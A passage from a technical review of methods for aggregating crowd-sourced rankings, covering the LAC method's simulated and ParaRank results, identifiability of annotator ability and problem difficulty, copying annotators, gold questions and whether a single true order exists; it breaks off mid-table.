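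Choosing among the submitted rankings is restrictive when lists are short and annotators are few. If ten people rank five items and each follows a Mallows model with φ = ½, each has about a 10% chance of submitting the true order, and the chance that nobody does is 33%. Braylan and colleagues therefore also offer a way to merge rankings, which averages each item's positions, giving more weight to the rankings that the model estimates are closer to the truth, and sorts the items by the result, as in a weighted Borda count.

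Other models for full rankings estimate only some of the three quantities. *Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (2016) infers a reliability weight for each ranker and a probability interval for the combined ranking, but has no parameter for difficulty. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) divides voters into experts, whose rankings cluster tightly around a central order, and non-experts, whose rankings cluster loosely around the same order. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) fits a model of this type to online workers and reports that it reproduces their behaviour well. Estimating how tightly rankings cluster for two groups takes far less data than estimating it for each person, but it doesn't distinguish between people in the same group.

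No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to estimate all three quantities from full rankings. An extension in *MoPLEx* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses a Mallows model whose spread depends on the prompt and the annotator's group, so some prompts can be harder than others. However, it has no ability score for each person, and every group has its own central order. Its distance counts only neighbouring items in the wrong order, with more weight near the top. If the true order is ABC, the distance is 2 for BAC and 1 for BCA, although BCA gets more pairs wrong. As with LAC's divisor, the worse of two rankings can therefore count as closer. *Bayesian Plackett--Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) groups both annotators and items, but all annotators rank items from one common list, so there is no separate difficulty to estimate for each problem.

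Most recent work on reliability concerns AI judges. The methods that *AGORA* (2026) reviews for combining such judges use labels, ratings or pairwise comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) gives each judge one reliability parameter in a Bradley–Terry model and learns it together with the items' scores, without human labels. One parameter per judge was often enough even when judges assessed several aspects of quality. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also gives each judge one parameter, and proves that its estimates of judge reliability and model quality converge on the true values as data accumulate. It provides confidence intervals for both, whereas Luo and colleagues offer neither a convergence proof nor confidence intervals for LAC.

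These pairwise models have far fewer parameters than LAC but still need enough data for each annotator. In the experiments in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), methods that estimate annotators' competence did best when there were enough comparisons to estimate the extra parameters reliably. In ParaRank, LAC has hundreds of rankings for each ability matrix but only about ten for each difficulty matrix, so its ability matrices are better supported by data.

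## How well joint estimation performed in tests

LAC may still work well despite the flaws in its equations, because a method can return the right orders even if its probabilities are far off. Luo and colleagues compared LAC with five other methods on simulated rankings and on ParaRank, and LAC had the highest position-wise accuracy (the share of positions that hold the correct item) every time.

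### Simulated annotators

Each simulated annotator has a confusion matrix with one row per position. The diagonal entry of each row is the chance of filling that position correctly. The researchers drew this entry at random between a minimum e and 1, then split the remaining probability at random among the wrong items. At e = 0.5, the average diagonal entry is therefore 0.75. To generate a ranking, the program draws an item for each position in turn, redraws if that item is already placed, and puts the last remaining item at the bottom.

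The tests varied five factors: the number of problems (100 to 500), the number of items in each (3 to 7), the number of annotators (10 to 18), the share of annotators who rank each problem (30% to 70%) and the minimum e (0.1 to 0.9).

The rival methods included the Bradley–Terry model. CondorcetFuse, from 2002, decides every pair by majority vote and looks for an order in which each item beats the next. St.Agg, from 2013, treats the reported positions as uncertain and averages over a probability distribution of positions. CrowdAgg, the method of *Listwise Approach for Rank Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, adds annotator quality to St.Agg. The newest method, CoarsenRank, comes from *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* by Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2019). It assumes the observed rankings are a slightly distorted version of data that would fit a standard model, such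 as Bradley–Terry, and fits the model to a neighbourhood of similar datasets.

The table shows the percentage of positions that each method filled correctly in lists of five items. The last row, which is not from the paper, follows from the simulation procedure if every matrix entry takes its average value.

| Method | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 68.4 | 79.9 | 89.2 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
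| CondorcetFuse | 56.9 | 65.8 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 95.4 |
| CrowdAgg | 54.3 | 63.4 | 72.7 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 53.8 | 64.3 | 74.2 | 84.7 | 94.8 |
| St.Agg | 51.1 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CoarsenRank | 47.6 | 56.8 | 67.0 | 79.1 | 91.6 |
| One average annotator | 51 | 61 | 71 | 82 | 94 |

LAC beats the best competing method by 11.5 points with the weakest annotators and by about 4 points with the strongest. But the competing methods barely improve on a single annotator. St.Agg does about as well as picking one person's ranking at random, and CoarsenRank does worse.

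The way the simulation generates errors helps to explain this. An annotator who wrongly puts B first cannot also put B second, so the program fills second place with one of the other items at random. As a result, at e = 0.5 an average annotator is about three times as likely to swap the best item with the worst (EBCDA) as with the second best (BACDE). People rarely confuse the best item with the worst, and LAC's own displacement penalty assumes that such large errors are less likely than small ones. Suppose two annotators write the correct order, ABCDE, and a third writes EBCDA. Bradley–Terry, which here sorts items by their Borda scores, returns BACED, which puts only one of the five items in the right position.

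Voting separately on which item belongs in each position is a much simpler method, and it would have suited these data better than the rivals LAC was compared with. With three annotators, it gets roughly 61% of positions right at e = 0.1 and 84% at e = 0.5, which closes about a third of the gap between CondorcetFuse and LAC in the first case and about two thirds in the second. LAC is still more accurate, but part of its lead arises because its rivals combine pairs or average positions, while both the errors in the data and the scoring concern exact positions.

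Luo and colleagues also compared LAC's estimated ability matrices with the true ones and found small errors in most cases. The small errors suggest that their program labels the matrix rows by position, as the simulation does, rather than by item, as the published equations do. There is no similar check for difficulty, because all simulated problems of the same length are equally difficult.

### Errors in the tables

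The paper gives the standard settings as e = 0.3, with half of the ten annotators ranking each problem, but the results don't match these settings. All six scores at e = 0.5 in the ability test are identical to the scores at a 30% share in the test that varies how many annotators rank each problem. The two standard values therefore seem to be swapped, and the scores in the table above come from three annotators per problem, not five.

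Another mistake affects the comparison between methods. In the test that varies the number of problems, the scores for 500 problems seem to come from two different settings.

| Method | Reported for 500 problems | Three annotators per problem | Five annotators per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 96.33 | 89.20 | 96.33 |
| Bradley–Terry | 81.53 | 74.17 | 81.53 |
| CondorcetFuse | 75.88 | 75.62 | 75.88 |
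| CrowdAgg | 72.72 | 72.72 | 81.36 |
| St.Agg | 71.20 | 71.20 | 78.88 |
| CoarsenRank | 67.03 | 67.03 | 72.57 |

The scores for LAC, Bradley–Terry and CondorcetFuse are based on five annotators, while those for the other three methods are based on three. If all six methods used five annotators, LAC's lead over CrowdAgg would shrink from 24 points to 15, but its lead over Bradley–Terry, the second-best method in this test, would stay the same.

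Some of the competing methods' results are also hard to believe. CondorcetFuse scores about 76% whether three, five or seven annotators rank each problem. It relies on majorities, so it should improve with more annotators: at e = 0.5, a majority of three average annotators puts A above B about 87% of the time, and a majority of seven does so about 95% of the time. St.Agg scores 78%, 61%, 72%, 59% and 77% on lists of three, four, five, six and seven items, and CrowdAgg's scores rise and fall in the same way, although nothing in the simulation makes lists with an even number of items harder. The paper doesn't explain CondorcetFuse's flat scores or the drops on even-length lists. Both could be due to faults in the programs, perhaps in how they handle ties.

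LAC's score rises from 86% on three items to 95% on seven. In the simulation, wrong answers scatter over more items as lists grow, so annotators are less likely to agree on the same mistake. Real lists would hardly become easier to rank as they grow. The number of problems makes almost no difference, with LAC scoring 96.0% for 100 problems and 96.3% for 500. Either 50 rankings per annotator are already enough to estimate ability, or LAC's lead doesn't depend much on learning about annotators.

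### ParaRank

ParaRank comes from the game company NetEase, which uses language models to write plots and quests. The events in these texts are sometimes in an illogical order, so the company wanted people to rearrange the sentences. It planned to train a reward model on the original and rearranged versions, then use that model to improve the language model.

Twenty-five crowd workers with good track records put the five sentences in each of 600 paragraphs in order. Ten workers ordered each paragraph, and each worker completed 239 paragraphs on average, which gave 5,981 rankings in four days. Human experts supplied the correct orders for scoring. The paper doesn't report how many experts ordered each paragraph or how often they agreed.

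Workers took 24.2 seconds on average to complete one ranking, and a paragraph has about 300 words. If both figures are right, the workers covered more than 700 words a minute, about three times normal reading speed, and many must have skimmed.

| Method | ParaRank, ten annotators per problem | Simulation, seven annotators per problem |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 79.26% | 98.60% |
| CoarsenRank | 73.52% | 78.31% |
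| CrowdAgg | 69.97% | 87.02% |
| St.Agg | 69.27% | 84.98% |
| Bradley–Terry | 68.93% | 85.09% |
| CondorcetFuse | 64.53% | 76.00% |

The lead over CoarsenRank is 5.7 points, or about 170 of the 3,000 positions. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for ParaRank, but with 600 paragraphs a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

All six methods did worse on ParaRank than in the simulation, even though ParaRank had more annotators per problem. Weaker annotators could be one reason. Another is that simulated annotators make their mistakes independently, so the mistakes cancel out as more annotators rank the same list. Real readers may all misunderstand the same sentence, and the sentences in some paragraphs may make sense in more than one order.

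### Possible reasons for LAC's lead

LAC differs from its rivals in several ways, and the paper never tests LAC with one part removed to see what changes. The most important difference is probably the data that each method could use. LAC estimated each worker's ability from about 239 rankings, while the rivals handled every paragraph separately. CrowdAgg, the only rival that models annotator quality, therefore had to estimate each worker's quality from a single ranking. Pan and colleagues warn that reliability estimates overfit in this situation, and they designed CoarsenRank to work without such estimates, which may be why it was the best of the rivals on ParaRank.

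A fairer comparison would use a method that, like LAC, assesses workers across all 600 paragraphs. Crowd-BT could do this with one agreement probability per worker and separate scores for the sentences of each paragraph. Meir and colleagues' proximity method could too, since it needs only each worker's average distance from the others. Neither method estimates difficulty, so if either came close to 79%, most of LAC's lead would be due to its assessment of the workers.

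If the letters stand for the sentences' original positions, LAC may also have benefited from its prior, which can then favour the language model's own order in doubtful cases. The rival methods had no access to this information. The paper doesn't report the score for the unchanged original paragraphs, which would be a useful baseline.

Position-wise accuracy counts an item one place off as wrong, the same as an item many places off. The lead might be smaller or larger if measured by Kendall distance, which the paper doesn't report. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on a validation set, which can't be done without some ground truth.

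Even a clear win on ParaRank would be weak evidence of how well LAC handles preferences. Experts can often work out the correct order of ParaRank's sentences from the text, because a sentence that mentions "the stolen sword" usually has to follow the one in which somebody steals it. Two answers to a request for advice may differ mainly in tone, in which case there may be no correct order to find. The paper also doesn't report whether NetEase's reward model, or the stories written with its help, improved when LAC supplied the orders.

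### Another simulation with ranked lists

Braylan and colleagues ran a simulation that does include difficulty. Each list had 50 items, and between 3 and 14 annotators picked and ordered what they thought were the top ten. Every annotator saw each item's true score plus random noise. The size of the noise was a number for the annotator multiplied by a number for the list. They compared MAS, their model of ability and difficulty, with an unweighted rule that picks the ranking closest on average to the others. The table shows each method's Kendall correlation with the true order. The last column gives the correlation between MAS's estimates of annotator error and the actual errors.

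| Annotators | Number per list | Unweighted rule | MAS | Estimated and actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very mixed | under 5 | 0.935 | 0.922 | 0.61 |
| Mostly average | under 5 | 0.916 | 0.900 | 0.31 |
| Mostly good | under 5 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.47 |
| Mostly poor | under 5 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.44 |
| Very mixed | 5 or more | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.82 |
| Mostly average | 5 or more | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.83 |

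With fewer than five annotators per list, MAS did worse than the unweighted rule in all four groups. Its estimates of ability were so imprecise that it often gave extra weight to the wrong people. With five or more, it did slightly better than the unweighted rule when abilities varied a lot, and no better or worse when most annotators had similar ability. The advantage had disappeared by 14 annotators per list.

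LAC, by contrast, beat its best rival by nearly 14 points with three annotators per list. The methods and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but Braylan and colleagues used an unweighted rule that suited their data, so their small differences are a more believable estimate of what weighting adds. However, their real datasets contained no rankings, so this result also comes only from simulated annotators.

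### How to test the value of difficulty

To find out whether modelling difficulty helps, researchers could run LAC twice on ParaRank, once as published and once with every entry of the difficulty matrices fixed at the same value, keeping everything else the same, including the starting values. The Mallows model from the previous section allows a cleaner test because it has only one difficulty number per problem, which can be estimated or fixed at 1. Repeating both tests with three, five and seven of the ten rankings per paragraph would show whether the result depends on the amount of data. The expert orders should be used only for scoring.

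Estimating difficulty would probably make little difference on ParaRank as it stands if NetEase assigned paragraphs at random, because every worker would then have received a similar mix of easy and hard ones. A more demanding test would discard some rankings so that half of the workers keep mostly easy paragraphs and the other half mostly hard ones. The version without difficulty should then underestimate the ability of the workers with hard paragraphs. If estimating difficulty doesn't improve the results even there, it doesn't justify hundreds of extra parameters.

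Evidence from simpler tasks is mixed. Lakshminarayanan and Teh found a benefit on one of their two sets of relevance ratings. Braylan and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which GLAD did not consistently beat Dawid–Skene, which has no difficulty parameter.

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of LAC, but *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) now provides a suitable second dataset. It contains 12,384 responses from 1,152 online workers, who judged four or five countries by population, films by lifetime earnings or paintings by auction price. Three of the nine question formats asked for a full ranking. The data include the correct orders and an identifier for each worker, and the lists are short enough for LAC. If the workers were spread evenly over the formats, each list of four has about 40 full rankings and each list of five has about 16.

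The dataset would be a hard test for LAC. No worker gave more than 12 full rankings, which is very little data for estimating an ability matrix with 12 free entries for four items or 20 for five. The crowd was also often wrong. In the format where workers ranked the items and also predicted the most common ranking, Borda count had an average Kendall correlation with the truth of 0.14 for lists of four and 0.07 for lists of five, so it ordered only 57% and 54% of pairs correctly. A method that also used the workers' predictions reached correlations of 0.65 and 0.83. LAC uses only the rankings, and when the consensus is this close to chance, a worker's agreement with it is weak evidence of ability.

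## What can and cannot be recovered without ground truth

More rankings reduce some errors in the estimated abilities and orders, but other errors would remain even with infinitely many rankings. This happens when two sets of parameter values give every possible dataset the same probability, so no data can distinguish them. A parameter is *identifiable* if different values of it always give different probabilities for the data.

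### Two changes that leave the data the same

In a simple model with abilities, annotator k has ability a, each item has a score s, and the chance of preferring i to j depends on the ability times the score gap:

$$P(k \text{ puts } i \text{ above } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

With an ability of 1 and a gap of 1 between the scores of i and j, the annotator puts i above j 73% of the time. An ability of 0.5 and a gap of 2 also give 73%, since the probability depends only on ability times gap. Doubling every score and halving every ability therefore changes no probability. This is harmless, because the order of the items and the ratios between abilities stay the same.

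An ability of −1 and a gap of −1 also give 73%, so, as with Crowd-BT, reversing the sign of every score and every ability leaves the fit unchanged. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out both symmetries in *am-ELO*, a method for ranking AI models from annotators' votes. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* proves that, if at least two items differ in quality, the only other symmetry in this model is adding a constant to all scores. If all items are equally good, every annotator is in effect tossing a coin, and the data contain no information about ability.

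Full rankings have the same problem. Under the Mallows model, a ranking that reverses d of the M pairs in the true order reverses M − d pairs in the opposite order. If the opposite order has a concentration of −θ, the weight of the ranking is

$$e^{\theta(M-d)}=e^{\theta M}\,e^{-\theta d}$$

The factor e^(θM) is the same for every ranking, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, leaving the original model.

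To exclude the reversed answer, Liu and colleagues assume that most annotators label responsibly, and they make the abilities add up to one. This constraint excludes the reversed answer only if total ability is positive, which a majority of sound annotators does not guarantee. If three annotators have an ability of 1 and two have an ability of −2, the total is −1, and the constraint yields the reversed ranking.

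Because each annotator has the same ability on every list, the model can't reverse the order of one list without affecting the others. A few lists with known orders therefore determine the direction of all lists that share annotators with them, directly or through other lists. This argument fails if difficulty can be negative, since a negative difficulty would reverse a single list. LAC's difficulty matrices create a similar problem, because each can fit either of two orders equally well.

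### How much overlap the estimates need

If only one annotator ranks each list and every true order is equally likely beforehand, the annotator's ranking is equally likely to be any order, whatever their ability or the problem's difficulty. Such rankings therefore contain no information about ability or difficulty, however many are collected.

With two annotators, there is agreement to measure. If they make independent errors on a share e of pairs, the earlier formula for their disagreement D can be rewritten as

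$$1-2D_{ij}=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

Two annotators who disagree on 26% of pairs could have error rates of 10% and 20%, or of 2% and 25%, because both combinations give a product of 0.48. A third annotator resolves this. If the third disagrees with the other two on 34% and 38% of pairs, the products are 0.32 and 0.24, and

$$(1-2e_1)^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

The error rates are therefore 10%, 20% and 30%, or 90%, 80% and 70%, since a square root can have either sign. The method also needs all three annotators to differ from chance. If the third answers at random, the calculation divides zero by zero, and the error rates of the other two remain as ambiguous as they were without the third.

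These error rates still don't separate ability from difficulty. In the next table, five people rank two large batches of lists, and all lists within a batch are equally difficult. Each entry is the share of pairs that a person orders correctly, which the formula above can recover because three people rank each batch.

| Annotator | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dee | 88% | – |
| Eli | 73% | – |
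| Fay | 73% | 62% |
| Gus | – | 73% |
| Hana | – | 62% |

Dee ordered pairs more accurately in batch 1 than Gus did in batch 2, which could reflect greater ability or an easier batch. Fay ranked both batches, so her results can be used to compare their difficulty. Under the Mallows model with ability divided by difficulty, the log odds of ordering a pair correctly equal that ratio. Fay's log odds fall from 1 in batch 1 to 0.5 in batch 2, so batch 2 is twice as difficult. Gus has log odds of 1 in batch 2 and would have 2 in batch 1, the same as Dee. If a sixth person had ranked batch 2 in Fay's place, the data would not show whether Dee and Gus differ in ability or their batches differ in difficulty.

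Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, describes how raters can end up in disconnected groups by accident. An organiser may plan for raters to change partners at every session, but unsupervised raters may keep the same partner throughout. Linacre recommends analysing the ratings as they come in, while there is still time to collect ratings that connect the groups. Afterwards, the analyst can only assume something like equal average ability across the groups, an assumption that helps some people and harms others. *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the analysis program Winsteps, explains that comparisons within a connected group remain valid, but that between groups the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

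The requirement for items is similar. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, item scores are identifiable after one constraint if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. A full ranking connects the items within its list but doesn't connect them to items in other lists, so the scores of answers to different prompts can't be compared. Only the annotators connect the lists.

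A single chain of comparisons is enough in theory but unreliable in practice. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* tests this with 45 AI models, which form 990 pairs, by varying the number of different pairs compared while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. With 44 pairs, the minimum that connects 45 models, the rank correlation with the result from the full design was 0.61. With 88 pairs it was 0.82, and with more pairs it ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 without a clear trend. The paper also reports that adding judges can make the ranking worse when the total number of comparisons is small, because each judge then contributes too few comparisons.

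If most lists can have only one annotator, a sensible design gives every annotator the same additional set of lists. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that a common set gave the smallest standard errors when only some examinees had two or more raters. Those raters gave scores and could differ in severity. Severity doesn't matter for rankings, but rankings also need a common link between annotators.

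Overlap alone is not enough for statistical models with more roles. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), AI models write questions, answer them and criticise the answers. The researchers considered estimating three kinds of strength together but decided against it. An answer that survives criticism may mean that the question was easy or that the critic missed an error, and these two explanations would change the estimates in opposite directions.

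### How many rankings a list needs

With enough overlap, precision depends on the amount of data. The table shows roughly how many annotators it takes for a 95% chance that the Kemeny order exactly matches the true order, if the annotators are equally able, follow the Mallows model and rank five items.

| Chance of ordering two neighbouring items correctly | Annotators per list |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11 |
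| 67% | 40 |
| 60% | 120 |

ParaRank's ten rankings per list would be enough only if the annotators were accurate. Knowing who is more able reduces the number of rankings needed when abilities vary a lot, but estimating ability also requires enough annotators. Meir and colleagues' bound on the error in an annotator's average distance depends on the number of annotators or the number of questions, whichever is smaller, so thousands of questions don't make up for having only a handful of annotators.

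### When several annotators copy one source

All of these calculations assume independent errors. Suppose five people rank hundreds of lists. Three of them copy from one source, such as by pasting every list into the same chatbot, and the source gets 30% of pairs wrong. The other two work independently and get 10% wrong.

The copiers never disagree with one another. A copier and an independent annotator disagree on 34% of pairs, and the two independent annotators disagree on 18%. The table compares the actual error rates with estimates from P-TD, which is based on average distances, and from EM after its inferred orders have converged to the source's rankings. They will converge to those rankings if EM starts from a majority vote.

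| | Actual errors | Average disagreement with others | P-TD estimate | EM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copier | 30% | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| Each independent annotator | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |

Both methods rate the copiers as the most able. P-TD gives each copier a weight of 2.8 and each independent annotator a weight of 1.5. If the analyst knew about the copying, the three copiers would count as one annotator with a weight of 0.8, and each independent annotator would have a weight of 2.2. As it is, the consensus reproduces the source, with three times as many errors as either independent annotator.

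A majority vote would make the same mistakes here, but it wouldn't also rate the copiers as nearly perfect. An organisation that dismissed the annotators with the lowest estimated ability would lose the only two who did the work. Copiers can distort the estimates even when they are a minority. With two copiers and three independent annotators, the average disagreement is 25.5% for the copiers and 26% for the independent annotators, so the copiers appear slightly more able despite making three times as many errors.

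Plain copying can show up as an unusually high number of identical rankings. Two independent annotators who each order neighbouring items correctly two times in three will submit identical rankings for only about 3% of five-item lists. If two such annotators match on most lists, they are probably not working independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, addresses dependence between sources in a different setting, where a database combines conflicting values from many providers.

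Partial dependence is much harder to detect, because a shared preference for confident wording raises agreement just as shared knowledge does.

### Why more data does not correct a wrong model

Collecting more rankings reduces random error but not this kind of bias. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* simulated the effect of a different wrong assumption, that all judges are equally reliable. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time. Coverage fell further as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals shrank around estimates that stayed biased. A model with a separate reliability for each judge kept its coverage close to 95%, but the simulated judges differed in exactly the way this model assumes.

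*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which modelling reliability doesn't help either. Three judges compare answers to a coding task. Answer A works but explains little, B reads well but has a hidden error that breaks it, and C is unfinished. The one coding expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while the two generalists prefer A only 15% of the time. If all three judge equally often, A wins 31% of its comparisons with B. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points after 100 comparisons and below 1 point after 10,000, by which time the wrong conclusion, that B is better, looks certain.

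A single reliability number per judge can't represent this disagreement. All three judges respond equally strongly to the panel's common ranking, but the expert and the generalists have different standards for a good answer. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second component to their model to describe systematic differences between judges. The model's estimates then show that the panel as a whole prefers B and that the expert prefers A.

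To separate the consensus from the judges' systematic differences, Yu and colleagues require those differences to average zero across judges. The consensus is therefore defined as the average of the judges' scores, and it depends on who sits on the panel. In the example, the generalists' preference for B is 3.5 times as strong as the expert's for A, so A would lead only if experts outnumbered generalists by more than 3.5 to one. We can't tell from the comparisons alone that the expert's opinion should count for more. We would have to know who the expert is or run the code.

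### A method that does not model errors

Another response is to assume less about how annotators err. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, propose a maximum score method called MASTER, which picks the order that agrees with as many of the annotators' pairwise preferences as possible. When every annotator ranks the whole list without ties, that order also minimises the total Kendall distance to their rankings, which makes it the Kemeny order.

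Zhang and Chen show that this order is reliable under a wider range of conditions than the derivation of the Kemeny rule from the Mallows model, which assumed one particular pattern of errors. They assume that raters' impressions of the items are independent and that, on every pair, every rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Raters may otherwise differ in any way, and a pair that is easy for one may be hard for another.

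Zhang and Chen prove that, under these assumptions and with items allocated fairly evenly to raters, the share of pairs in the wrong order approaches zero as the number of raters grows. If everyone ranks all n items, the number of raters should be large compared with log(n)/q². Here q is the smallest difference, over all raters and pairs, between the chance of ordering a pair correctly and the chance of ordering it incorrectly. Halving q therefore quadruples the number of raters needed, much as in the table of annotators per list above.

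In the simulations, 10,000 raters each ranked a few of 100 items. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the wrong order. The parametric method is Bradley–Terry for pairs and Plackett–Luce for longer rankings.

| Items per rater | How the data arose | Borda | Parametric method | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | accuracy varies at random | 8.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | pairs far apart in rank tend to be harder | 12.5 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
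| 2 | Bradley–Terry model | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 3–5 | half of the items have ten times the noise | 34.0 | 20.4 | 8.9 |
| 3–5 | weak items sometimes get a very high score | 32.2 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| 3–5 | Plackett–Luce model | 35.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

MASTER did far better when the parametric model was wrong and somewhat worse when it was right. All six simulations satisfied MASTER's assumptions. Borda did so badly in the last three because strong items mostly competed with other strong items, which can't happen when everyone ranks the same short list.

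On real data, the methods can differ considerably. In a survey, 5,000 people each ranked 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. Plain tuna came third under Plackett–Luce but eighth under MASTER, which placed seven kinds above it because a majority preferred each of them to tuna. Some of these majorities were as small as 51%. There is no correct order of sushi against which to check the two results.

Finding the best order of 100 items is NP-hard, so Zhang and Chen start from an approximate solution and try all rearrangements of three neighbouring items at a time. Their guarantee holds if the result agrees with the raters at least as well as the true order does, which happened in over 95% of their simulations.

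But MASTER doesn't solve the problems described above. Copiers violate its assumption that raters are independent, and the two generalists violate its assumption that every rater is right more often than wrong. It also gives every rater the same weight and treats each list separately, so it uses no information about an annotator from other lists.

### Hidden questions with known answers

The most direct remedy is to include some ground truth. An organisation can mix lists with known orders, often called gold questions, into the normal work without telling annotators which ones they are.

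Very few known pairs are enough to rule out the reversed solution. If 25 annotators each judge five known pairs, their overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a crowd that is right 67% of the time from one that is right 33% of the time. Five known pairs per annotator were also enough to correct the direction in the earlier Crowd-BT simulation.

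Measuring individual ability takes more ground truth. To distinguish a copier who gets 30% of pairs wrong from an independent annotator who gets 10% wrong, each needs to judge about 30 pairs whose correct order is known before the expected difference in their error rates is twice its standard error. A five-item list contains ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so three lists would give somewhat less information than 30 separate pairs.

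Gold questions also have to resemble the real task. A list in which one answer is plainly wrong is easy to write, but it mainly tests whether annotators are paying attention. A chatbot might order such a list perfectly and still share a bias with its users on harder lists. When answers differ mainly in tone, there may be no order that experts would accept as correct.

### Starting values and repeated lists

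Known answers can also supply the starting abilities for EM, as they did for Crowd-BT. Without known answers, starting every annotator with the same positive ability amounts to trusting the majority. Starting every annotator at zero fails in the model at the beginning of this section, because the scores then have no effect on the probabilities.

Researchers often run EM from many random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This helps avoid poor local solutions, but it can't choose between an order and its reverse, which have the same likelihood. With the three copiers, it may even select the wrong answer, because a model that treats them as independent experts assigns a high likelihood to their perfect agreement.

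Repeating some lists measures how consistent each annotator is, which can expose random clicking but not shared bias. Someone who makes independent errors on 10% of pairs will contradict their own earlier ranking on 18%, and someone with 30% errors will do so on 42%. But a person who always prefers the longest answer will be perfectly consistent, and a person who submits every order backwards will be as consistent as a careful annotator. Annotators who remember their first ranking will also look more reliable than they are.

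### Asking for numbers as well as rankings

Another kind of repetition is to ask for the same information in a different form. In *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 online workers to order images by the number of dots in them. Each set had 30 images with 50 to 79 dots, and each worker ordered selections of two, three, five and six images. After each ordering, the worker also guessed the number of dots in each image.

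Half of the workers entered their guesses while looking at the order they had just chosen. The other half saw the images again one at a time, in random order. The second group's guesses agreed less with their rankings. In the five-image task, the median correlation between a worker's ranking and the order implied by their guesses was 0.31 in the second group and 0.60 in the first.

When the same optimisation method was used to combine rankings and guesses in the five-image task, the combined results had 16% of pairs wrong for 30 workers who saw the images separately, compared with 34% for 300 workers who saw their earlier order. Yoo and colleagues suggest that people who can see their first answer are less likely to correct its mistakes. Showing the images separately took about 21 seconds longer for five images and about 28 seconds longer for six.

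A simple method of combining the answers was about as accurate as a complicated optimisation method. The simple method turns each worker's guesses into a second ranking and applies Borda count to all the rankings together. With 300 workers and five images, it got 3.8% of pairs wrong, against 4.3% for the optimisation method. Borda took less than a second, while the optimisation method often reached its ten-minute limit.

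Collecting rankings and guesses from the same people also helped. In the three-image task, 100 workers who gave both had a median error of 14%. When 100 workers gave only rankings and another 100 gave only guesses, the error was 18%, and with 150 in each group it was 15%. An earlier study that Yoo and colleagues cite also found that combining rankings and guesses consistently beat rankings alone.

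The same procedure would be easy to try with AI answers. Annotators could rank four answers and later score each one separately, and the analyst could convert the scores into a second ranking to avoid differences in how people use the scale. Combining the two rankings should help mainly by cancelling random errors that differ between the tasks. An annotator who believes an invented statistic while ranking will probably believe it again while scoring, so that error would remain.

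## Whether one true order exists

Every method so far assumes that each problem has a true order. Whether that makes sense depends on the question the annotators answer.

### Facts, standards and preferences

In a factual task, such as ordering cities by population, a true order exists even if no annotator knows it. All the annotators can be wrong, and a census would show their error.

When annotators apply a written standard, the true order is the one that a perfectly careful reader of the guidelines would produce. Rewriting the guidelines can change that order, and unclear guidelines may leave it undefined. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this prescriptive annotation and distinguishes it from descriptive annotation, in which annotators report their own beliefs. The paper recommends that dataset creators explicitly choose one of the two.

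When people rank answers by personal preference, each person may have a true order, but these orders need not agree. The group has a single order only after somebody chooses a rule for combining them, and the Kemeny rule and Borda count can produce different orders. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that variation between annotators is information researchers should keep.

A single list can involve all three kinds of question. Four answers about a headache drug may differ in whether they give the right dose, include a warning that the guidelines require, and have a friendly tone. An annotator has to weigh these differences against one another to rank the answers, and the ranking doesn't show how much weight each one got.

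### Seven for brevity, three for detail

Suppose ten annotators rank many lists, each with a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Seven prefer shorter answers and three prefer longer ones, so the two groups' preferred orders are opposite. Each annotator judges every pair separately and misjudges 10% of pairs by their own standard. Two annotators with the same preference then disagree on 18% of pairs, and two with opposite preferences disagree on 82%.

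The table compares the estimates from P-TD, the shortcut based on average distances, with those from an EM method that assumes one order per list and starts from a majority vote.

| | Errors by own standard | Average disagreement with others | P-TD estimate | EM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each brevity annotator | 10% | 39% | 15% | 10% |
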